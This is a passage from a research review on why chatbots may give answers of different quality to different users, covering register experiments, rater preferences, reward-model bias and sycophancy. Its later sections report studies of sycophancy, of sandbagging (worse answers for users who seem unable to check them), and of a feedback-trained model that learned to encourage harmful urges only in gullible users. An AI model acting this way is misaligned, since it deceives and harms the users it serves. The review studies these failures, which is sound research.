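Bell similarly asked whether people respond to a listener's personal characteristics, general style, or particular features of speech. He describes an experiment in which Thai speakers talked to two native speakers of standard Thai, one ethnically Chinese and one ethnically Thai. The speakers used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the Chinese listener, although she didn't speak that way herself. Her identity was enough to change their speech, but Bell thought people most likely respond to all three.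 A model could also respond to all three.

The paired Iranian biographies were worded so similarly that Claude had almost no difference in style to copy or in quality to match. The gap between its answers is therefore hard to explain unless Claude inferred something about a person. That person could still have been the writer Claude was imitating rather than the reader it was addressing.

### A test with two registers

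Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, changed the user's writing and kept the task the same. They took 427 real requests for help with workplace writing (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two *registers*, or ways of phrasing. The women-associated version had more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words like "we" and "our". The men-associated version was more direct and used "I" and "my". One request became "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" in the women-associated version and "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in the men-associated version.

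Van Koevering and Field sent both versions to GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. Developers have since replaced all four. The women-associated requests tended to get answers with shorter words and easier sentences. The pattern was clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, where the small sample made differences hard to detect. GPT-4's answers to these requests were also less formal in all three kinds of document. Word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, though Van Koevering and Field describe the answers to women-associated requests as shorter too.

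They then tested whether the models were simply copying the prompt. For politeness, there is strong evidence against this, because the women-associated requests had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers but the answers were no more polite. The models seem to have based their level of politeness on the type of document.

The evidence is weaker for complexity. Van Koevering and Field checked how well each measure of a prompt, such as its readability, predicted the same measure of GPT-4's answer. The best predictor explained 34% of the variance between answers, and most explained far less. They conclude that copying cannot account for the register effect. However, most of the variance comes from differences between tasks, so a prompt's complexity could transmit the whole register effect and still explain very little of the variance. Suppose, for example, that register changes readability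 by 2 points, while answers to different requests vary with a standard deviation of 10. Register then accounts for only about 1% of the variance. A better test would measure how much of the gap between registers remains when prompts are equally complex.

The rewriting may also have changed more than register. Three human raters judged by majority vote that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, but they found the women-associated versions less realistic (3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33). A model that matches the quality of its input might therefore have been responding to awkward prose. In the mid-year review example, the model also opened its answer to the women-associated version with "I'd be happy to help you compose an email". This informal, easy-to-read opening could lower the scores even if the email itself were the same.

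Van Koevering and Field tested whether stated gender matters by adding an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the answers, while the effect of register remained. If the models had been simplifying their answers because they inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too. Names are a fairly weak cue, though, since people often ask for documents on someone else's behalf. The models could also have been inferring something that a first name doesn't reveal, such as how senior or confident the user is.

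### Plainer answers can be better

None of these measures shows that the women-associated requests got worse answers. A lower reading level is often an advantage in an email. In the only direct comparison of how the documents come across, GPT-4 judged 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters. It rated the writer of the men-associated version as more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women-associated version in 11, and called 67 a tie. Its ratings of who seemed smarter were similar. Van Koevering and Field treat this check as preliminary, because it covered only part of the data and used one judgment per pair.

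The right level of formality for an email depends on who will receive it. A user may write casually to a chatbot and still need a formal letter for a board of directors. Van Koevering and Field therefore suggest training models to write for the document's audience instead of reacting to the register of the request. In Bell's terms, the user is the addressee of the chatbot's reply, while the board is the addressee of the letter.

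### Where register appears in the network

Van Koevering and Field also looked for register inside Llama 3.2, an open model with three billion parameters and 28 layers. They trained probes on its activations, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. The probes distinguished the two registers 96% of the time after the first layer and 98.8% at layer 5, and stayed above 96% through the last layer. Probes for the gender of the sign-off name also did best at layer 5, but reached only 72%.

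These scores are weak evidence about whether the model estimates who the user is. GPT-4 deliberately added hedges and tag questions to one version of each request, so a program that counts words should separate the versions easily. By Garg's standard, the baseline is therefore very high. The probes also did no better than chance on the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. This is odd because the average of these embeddings reflects which words a prompt contains, so it should already have distinguished the registers.

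Van Koevering and Field used *activation patching* to find out which layers influence the output. While the model processed a women-associated request, they replaced the activations at one layer with those from the matching men-associated request, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The changes were largest for layers 0 to 7 and gradually shrank in later layers. But replacing the activations at an early layer is almost the same as replacing the prompt, so any rewording could produce a large change there. Patching in activations from a paraphrase in the same register would show how much of the change is due to register.

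In their abstract, Van Koevering and Field write that the model encodes names and register in the same representational space, and suggest that the two share a mechanism. But in their analysis of the probes, they describe the two as largely orthogonal, meaning that the model can represent one almost independently of the other. If so, the model is probably not using register as a stand-in for gender. They did not run these tests on a base model, so the results can't show whether the effect of register comes from pretraining.

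### Changing the training text

A direct test of the pretraining hypothesis would have to change the text a model learns from, which none of the experiments described above does. Researchers could label documents by intended reader, remove those in which beginners get worse answers, and train one model on the full collection and another on what remains. If the hypothesis is right, the second model should show a smaller gap between the arms of a counterfactual pair. Andreas's encyclopedia would be an easier place to start, because its authors could write less accurate articles for one kind of reader.

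The Codex researchers proposed something similar for quality. Developers could remove buggy code before training, or label code by its quality and then always ask the finished model for the "high quality" kind. If they labeled the invented forum's answers by accuracy, they could ask the model for accurate answers whatever the user's spelling suggested. Alexei's broken English would then have much less influence on whether his answer was right.

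A quality label also seems safer than a label naming the intended reader. Asking for text written for experts might make Alexei's answer more accurate but too hard for him to follow. And if developers removed everything written for beginners, they would lose many plain explanations that help readers like him.

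## Raters and their preferences as a source

Post-training could create a gap in quality between the answers Alexei and the neuroscientist get, even if the base model would write equally good answers for both. If raters prefer different answers depending on who seems to be asking, the assistant will learn to answer differently too.

### How developers collect preferences

Preference datasets differ in who wrote the prompt and whose needs the rater has in mind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, real users vote between answers that usually come from different models. A third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), uses requests for advice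 from the forum Reddit instead of hired raters, and upvotes serve as evidence of which of two replies people preferred.

Two newer datasets record more about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. They wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A survey links every rating to the participant's age, education, command of English and other traits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators hired in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the annotator chose from four answers.

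HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, or nearly 1,500 each on average. It does not record who made which choice, so nobody can check whether some groups of raters preferred different answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic detail as fine as PRISM's. Even PRISM's sample leans white, Western and educated, and all its participants speak English.

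Raters can also influence a model even if its developers hired none. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, collects no new human labels and takes its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing open reward model. Other developers use synthetic data and model judges. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this shifts decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge model and whoever writes its instructions.

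### How much raters differ

Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how often each beat the others in PRISM's ratings. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These rankings are noisy, since random samples of 100 participants produced no clear leader among the top ten models. Groups also talked about different things, with older participants asking more about elections and travel, so some of the differences may reflect how well the models handle each group's topics. But people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

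*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, found that model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models, with each person's messages going to two models at once. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in preference could move a model several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants. They did not sample by education, the trait that mattered most in Alexei's case.

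Other evidence suggests that groups are more alike. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose between two actions in everyday scenarios. Different demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. But the raters were judging behaviour in a scenario, not the quality of a chatbot's answer.

### What pooling loses

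A standard reward model has no input that identifies the rater. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer 1 and 30% always prefer answer 2. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives answer 1 a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points. It would give the same lead if every rater were unsure and picked answer 1 seven times out of ten, so the scores do not show whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. Reinforcement learning favours answer 1 in both cases.

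Kirk and colleagues estimated how this affects the people who disagree. In their American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice from the models on offer. They also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white rather than representative of the population, the population as a whole seemed slightly better off, but non-white participants were worse off.

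Raters also can't reward an answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether models' answers to everyday requests reflected traditional or secular values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised the share to 60%. The same problem could affect quality. If every candidate answer to Alexei's question leaves out the same fact, raters' choices among them can't teach the reward model to score answers with that fact higher.

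Pooling raters' preferences serves some people badly by giving everyone the answer the majority prefers. This is a different problem from giving Alexei a worse answer than the neuroscientist.

### Why a gap needs an interaction

Take one question and let only the user's identity vary. The reward for answer y when user a is asking can be split into three parts:

r(a, y) = s(y) + b(a) + t(a, y).

- s(y) is the *shared* part, which depends only on the answer. A bonus for clear formatting belongs here.
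- b(a) is the *baseline*, which depends only on the prompt and raises or lowers every answer to that user equally.
- t(a, y) is the *interaction*, the extra reward an answer gets because this particular user is asking.

When a rater compares two answers for the same user, the baseline cancels:

r(a, y₁) − r(a, y₂) = s(y₁) − s(y₂) + t(a, y₁) − t(a, y₂).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports experiments that compare answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would reveal something about the baseline, but the baseline still could not change which answer wins for a given user.

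Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If p₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

p(y | a) ∝ p₀(y | a) · exp(r(a, y) / β).

The baseline cancels here as well. Without an interaction, training multiplies the odds of a good answer over a bad one by the same factor for every user, so two users who start with equal odds end with equal odds, whatever the raters' tastes.

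The shared part can still change the size of an existing gap. Suppose a pretrained model answers correctly 90% of the time for the neuroscientist and 60% for Alexei, or odds of 9 and 1.5. If a shared reward for accuracy multiplies both odds by four, the rates rise to 97% and 86%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 12. If a shared reward for an attractive kind of error divides both odds by four, the rates fall to 69% and 27%, and the gap grows to 42 points. In all three cases the neuroscientist's odds are six times Alexei's. A developer who sees a gap widen during reinforcement learning should therefore compare odds before concluding that the reward treats users differently.

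Two papers give some evidence of how large the interaction is in real reward models. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the inputs to reward models and found that removing the question disturbed the ranking of answers less than the other changes did. This suggests a large shared part, at least for reasoning problems, where a written solution often makes the question obvious. *RMGAP* (2026) rewrote prompts so that each called for a different style of answer. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 used in *Rufus-Air* scored the fitting answer higher in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores respond to the intended audience, but they are unreliable even when the prompt states who the audience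 is.

### Which explanations involve an interaction

If the pool of raters is unrepresentative (mostly educated Americans, for example), the reward model learns to favor the answers they prefer. This skew affects answers to all users in the same way. Alexei may like the resulting answers less than the neuroscientist does, but the skew alone can't explain why Claude answered the two differently.

Petrova and colleagues cite research by Hosking and others showing that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and is biased by how assertive an answer sounds. If raters make this mistake equally often whoever is asking, it affects all users alike. It can produce a gap between users if it is more common for some prompts. Experts tend to ask harder questions, whose answers raters may be unable to check, so raters may reward accuracy less consistently when a prompt sounds expert. If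 a reward model applied this pattern to easy questions too, experts would get worse answers than other users. That would fit the smoking audit, where experts tended to get fewer facts, but it is the reverse of what happened to Alexei.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower because raters prefer to hear what they already believe. But if poorly informed people rated everyone's prompts, the neuroscientist would also get answers that confirm their beliefs. For only Alexei to get such answers, the prompt has to reveal something about the rater. This can happen in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where raters write their own prompts. If people with little schooling write in a recognisable way and also vote for confirming answers, a reward model can learn to connect the two.

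**Raters who imagine what the asker needs.** A rater might read a villager's question and choose the answer she thinks he could follow, but choose a different one for a neuroscientist. This is an interaction between the asker and the preferred answer, whatever the rater's own background. The simpler wording may suit the villager. But she has to choose a whole answer, so if the simpler one leaves out the fact that the day of ovulation varies, the reward model learns to favour that omission too. This matters only if raters see enough prompts that suggest who is asking.

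In real preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for answers that validate the user was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. But these users asked different questions from users who seemed willing to hear it, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter.

### Identity sentences attached to the answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested how statements of identity affect reward. They trained reward models on SHP and HH-RLHF, then added sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of the answers, leaving the user's question unchanged.

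One test compared answers that were identical except for a sentence stating the writer's gender. An unbiased reward model should choose each version half the time, so the researchers reported the *win-rate deviation*, which is the win rate minus 0.5. For a Llama 2 model trained on Reddit's legal advice, the deviation for "I am a woman" over "I am a man" was 0.40, so the model chose the woman's version about 90% of the time. It chose the woman's version over the answer with neither sentence almost 99% of the time. Even a tiny difference in reward can produce a high win rate, because it decides every comparison between texts that are otherwise identical.

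The researchers also tested whether the preference is strong enough to matter. They added sentences to pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and measured how often the reward model still agreed with the people's choice. Without an added sentence, it agreed 79% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Added to the better answer | Nothing added to the worse | "I am a man" added to the worse | "I am a woman" added to the worse |
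|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3.7 | −18.0 |
| "I am a man" | +1.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman" | +9.0 | +5.8 | −0.1 |

Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the sentence often outweighed the quality of the advice. When both answers had the same sentence, accuracy barely changed. Sentences about race had a similar effect. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points when they differed between the two answers and by less than half a point when they matched.

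In the notation above, the sentence is part of y, so the test measures the shared part of the reward. The sentence reads as a statement by whoever is giving the advice. If reinforcement learning exploited the bias, the assistant might claim to be a woman, and the incentive to do so would be the same for every user. Kumar and colleagues use the sentences as stand-ins for identity information that could appear elsewhere, such as earlier in a conversation. But a user's identity is the same for both candidate answers, so the closest cases in their table are those where both answers contain matching sentences, and there almost nothing changed. This is only weak evidence against an interaction, because the sentence was still in the answers and an average can hide changes in individual pairs.

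The training data seems to have caused the bias. Before training, the base models had different preferences. After training on SHP, they all favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to favour "black" over the other racial terms. Models trained on HH-RLHF, which contains machine-generated answers, gave the highest scores to answers with no added sentence and often favoured "white" over "black".

Kumar and colleagues also tested a remedy. They made three extra copies of each training example, added randomly chosen identity sentences to the two answers, and kept the original label. Because the sentences were random, using them would not help a reward model predict which answer people preferred. The shifts in accuracy became much smaller, and the preference between "woman" and "man" nearly disappeared, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. Training with racial sentences also reduced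 the effect of the gendered ones, though by less. The retrained models still clearly favoured answers with no identity sentence.

This remedy makes a reward model ignore the identity stated in an answer. To make it ignore the user's identity, developers would have to put the added sentences in the question instead. They would also have to exclude requests where identity should matter, because the method assumes that the added sentence never changes which answer is better.

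### Dialect in the question and the answer

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, come closer to varying the user. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to translate them from mainstream American English into African American Language (AAL, also called AAVE). They tested 17 reward models on both versions. Every model chose the better answer less often in AAL. The drop averaged 4 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for 12 of them.

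The researchers translated both the prompts and the answers, so this drop combines the effects of the user's dialect and the answer's dialect. In one of their examples, the answers' dialect alone changed the reward model's choice. The question, "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?", was the same in both versions. The reward model chose the answer that recommended a health professional when the answers were in mainstream English, but chose the one that offered to read the results when they were in AAL.

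Another of their experiments separates the two effects better by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing the scores of the same answer in each dialect. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, whichever dialect the prompt was in. The average effect size was about 0.62 standard deviations for mainstream prompts and 0.57 for AAL prompts. These figures would be far apart if the user's dialect strongly influenced which dialect was rewarded. Most of the preference is therefore shared across users, and it pushes the assistant towards mainstream English for everyone.

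Mire and colleagues see this as a harm because it treats one group's language as the norm. They also cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English, so these users may not want a chatbot to match their dialect.

The translations may exaggerate the preference. In earlier tests, AAL speakers rated the naturalness of the translation software's output 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people instead, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference. But those pairs were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither set of results is conclusive.

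Reward models may still judge quality less reliably when a user writes in dialect. This is plausible because Mire and colleagues found little African American Language (AAL) in the datasets used to train these models. Researchers could test it by translating only the prompt into AAL and checking whether the reward model still picks the better of two answers in mainstream English.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

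Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on opinion questions and compared the answers they scored highly with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they largely agreed on which groups they matched best. They most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. A reward model can therefore favour the opinions of less educated people while an assistant gives them worse answers, because matching a group's opinions on politics and family life has little bearing on whether its members get correct answers to factual questions, such as the day of ovulation.

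Elle then tested whether adding demographic information to the prompt would move the reward models' scores towards the opinions of the named group. One of the three prompt types, for example, told the model to answer as if its sex were female. The effects were tiny (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched a group better without the added text.

The added text did change scores on a separate test of stereotypes, but the direction depended on the model. Two models became more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one became less likely. These prompts also describe the person answering, whereas Alexei's biography describes the person asking. The models are old too, since Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024.

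### Changing the raters

Recruiting a wider range of raters, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, should mainly change the shared part of the reward. That could make the assistant's answers suit more people, and it would narrow an existing gap if the new raters rewarded accuracy more. It would do little about raters who simplify answers for people like Alexei, unless the new raters have different ideas about what he needs. If the new raters judge answers to their own prompts, a more varied pool also gives the reward model more ways to connect how people write with what they like.

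Researchers could test whether raters are the source of an interaction by showing them the same two answers to a counterfactual pair of prompts, with half the raters seeing the question from Alexei and half seeing it from the neuroscientist. If raters chose the complete answer less often for Alexei, the preference data would already contain the gap. If they chose it equally often but the trained reward model still scored it lower for him, the cause would be the model or its training. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, enough to show how people disagree about the same answers, but its prompts do not come in counterfactual pairs.

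## Reward for answers tailored to the user

If answers score higher when they fit the person asking, reinforcement learning will teach an assistant to fit its answers to that person. The assistant can agree with what the user has said, or it can adjust to who the user seems to be, for example by giving a villager less detail than a neuroscientist. Most research on sycophancy is about agreement. Alexei's case is different because his biography contained no opinion on the test questions.

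### Whether raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, changed their answers to suit the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said he was really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user said he liked it.

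The researchers then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

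In a further test, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This may be partly because the reward model gives lower scores to answers without explanations. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a similar reward model, so these wrong answers were unusually likely to score well.

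Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis of preference data and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less validating answer. How much raters reward unwarranted agreement seems to depend on who they are and what the developers ask them to judge.

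If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, some users can get worse answers than others even if raters treat everyone alike. Users who hold more false beliefs will state more of them, so an assistant that agrees with everyone will tell these users more falsehoods.

### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning increases agreement with a false belief. Suppose a user has stated such a belief, and a share q of the starting model's answers agree with it. Let r and β be the reward and the penalty strength, as in the previous section. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. The ideal result of training changes the share of agreeing answers by

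q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / (q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀).

Agreement therefore increases when m₁ is larger than m₀. With a strong penalty, this means agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but when the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

For example, suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 4, for an average of 0.4. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree, training with β = 4 lowers the share to about 19%. Training with β = 1 raises it to about 37%, because it strongly favors the rare agreeing answers that score 4. A developer who checks only average rewards would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

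Because of the factor q(1 − q), training changes little when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. The trained model should therefore be least likely to confirm users' false beliefs about facts that the starting model already states firmly to everyone.

Optimising a reward can increase or reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

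Developers who replace raters with a model judge can introduce the same pressure through its instructions. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 values they had chosen as likely to favour agreement. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the others. At step 10, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

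### Profiles and memory

An assistant that stores information about its user can tailor its answers more closely to that user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

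Adding a short profile that a model had written from a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused much of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic even after artificial conversations with no information about the user, so part of its change came from the length of the input.

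Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and students' gender or politics. The study had 38 students, so it could have missed a modest link, and it did not test for a link with education. In a separate test on political topics, the model's answers moved closer to a student's views only when it could infer those views correctly.

In a larger test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions that were each written for a particular invented user and contained a claim that usually deserved a challenge. Placing that user's profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile instead made little difference.

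The same claim therefore went unchallenged more often when the profile matched it. But the researchers had written each claim to suit its profile, so a matching profile also made the claim more relevant to the conversation. The result doesn't show that models agree more with one kind of person than another. The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

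Memory can also introduce errors. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant, to see whether the assistant confirms them anyway.

### Users who cannot check the answer

Like Poole-Dayan and colleagues after them, Perez and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that training on approval could make a model less accurate for users who seem uneducated. They called this *sandbagging*, in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem unable to check them, even if those users have expressed no view. They tested it by placing biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions.

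To sandbag, a model has to estimate the user's ability and change its answer based on that estimate. Ordinary agreement requires only the opinion stated in the prompt. Giving the correct answer in simpler words isn't sandbagging, since the user still gets the facts. A test of sandbagging must therefore leave out the user's opinion and score factual accuracy separately from style.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff could not reproduce the effect in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, on 750 reasoning questions, adding a biography of either a more educated or a less educated user. Accuracy fell by about one point with both kinds of biography, and averaged 0.1 points higher for the less educated users.

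This is evidence against a large, general effect, but it doesn't rule out the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. In their study, Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the highly educated one on both question sets. Chance alone would produce differences of around two points between two sets of 750 answers from a model that is right 85% of the time. Claude's largest drop was for a less educated Iranian. Vaugrante and colleagues also left out TruthfulQA. A model that had learned to say what people expect would have less opportunity to do so on reasoning problems, which often have no popular misconception to repeat.

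Neither study shows whether approval causes such a gap. Shapira and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues among the evidence that larger models are more sycophantic, but they define sycophancy as agreement with a user's stance, a different behaviour from the one discussed here.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), provides better evidence that a model trained on user approval can learn to treat users differently. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as using drugs. Users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot approved when it encouraged these urges. The rest preferred sound advice, and were described in ways that implied they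 could make their own decisions.

The model learned to encourage the gullible users and advise the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible. It learned this because the researchers had made the reward for an answer depend on the user, which is the kind of interaction described in the previous section. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, because most of the harm was limited to particular users.

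The experiment shows what a model can learn when approval differs sharply between users and the prompt reveals which user is which, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback has this pattern. The model learned to give harmful encouragement rather than wrong facts, so the experiment is only an analogy for Alexei's case.

### The same answer under two prompts

Demir and colleagues looked for an interaction in a real reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. For each prompt in their invariant pairs, they sampled 16 answers from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. They scored each answer under its own prompt and under the other prompt in the pair. They kept only answers without gendered or racial words that would need changing, so the reward model scored the same answer both times.

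The table shows how much higher answers scored under the white or male prompt.

| Comparison | All answers | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the black or female prompt | Share scoring higher under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 | 69.0% |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 | 73.8% |

The scores combine two effects. Identical answers score about 0.24 points higher under white and male prompts, whichever prompt they were written for. Answers also score higher under the prompt they were written for. This *own-prompt bonus* is half the difference between the two middle columns, or (0.331 − 0.153) / 2 ≈ 0.09 for race and (0.379 − 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.15 for gender.

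The bonus is small compared with the changes in individual answers' scores, which moved up or down by an average of about 0.5 points for race and 0.4 for gender. But the audit may understate the bonus, because it left out most of the answers that mention a person's race or gender, and those are probably the most tailored.

### Why one effect cancels and the other does not

Demir and colleagues trained their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*,

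Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The preference for white and male prompts cancels out because it shifts every answer in a group equally. Adding 0.24 points to each answer also raises the group's mean by 0.24, so each answer's advantage over the mean stays the same.

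The own-prompt bonus doesn't cancel, because only some answers in a group get it. Suppose two answers are equally good, but answer W is typical of what the model writes for the white prompt and answer B is typical of what it writes for the black prompt. The scores below are invented to match the audit's averages for race.

| Prompt | Score of W | Score of B | Mean | Advantage of W | Advantage of B |
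|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.33 | 10.24 | 10.285 | +1 | −1 |
| Black | 10.00 | 10.09 | 10.045 | −1 | +1 |

The advantages depend only on how the two answers compare under the same prompt, so both answers scoring higher under the white prompt does not affect them. W leads by 0.09 under the white prompt, and B leads by 0.09 under the black one. Training therefore makes W more common for white users and B more common for black users, although either answer would have served both groups.

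The advantages are as large as 1 here only because the group contains nothing else. A real group has 16 answers that differ in many ways. If their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the bonus would separate W and B by only 0.09 in advantage. But the bonus would push in the same direction at every step, and GRPO never compares the two arms, so nothing in training would correct the drift.

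The constant preference could still cause harm in other procedures. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a model only on answers that scored above a fixed cut-off, more of the answers to white and male prompts would be included.

### Training from an almost invariant model

To test whether reinforcement learning creates or widens gaps, Demir and colleagues started from a model with almost none. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on conversations that never mention a person, then trained it on invariant pairs with plain GRPO, using Skywork's score as the only reward.

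The model's answers to unrelated questions scored higher as training went on, but by several measures it also became less invariant:

- On DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, the difference in the model's leaning towards "yes" between black and white people, and between women and men, grew. These are the people the decision is about, not the users.
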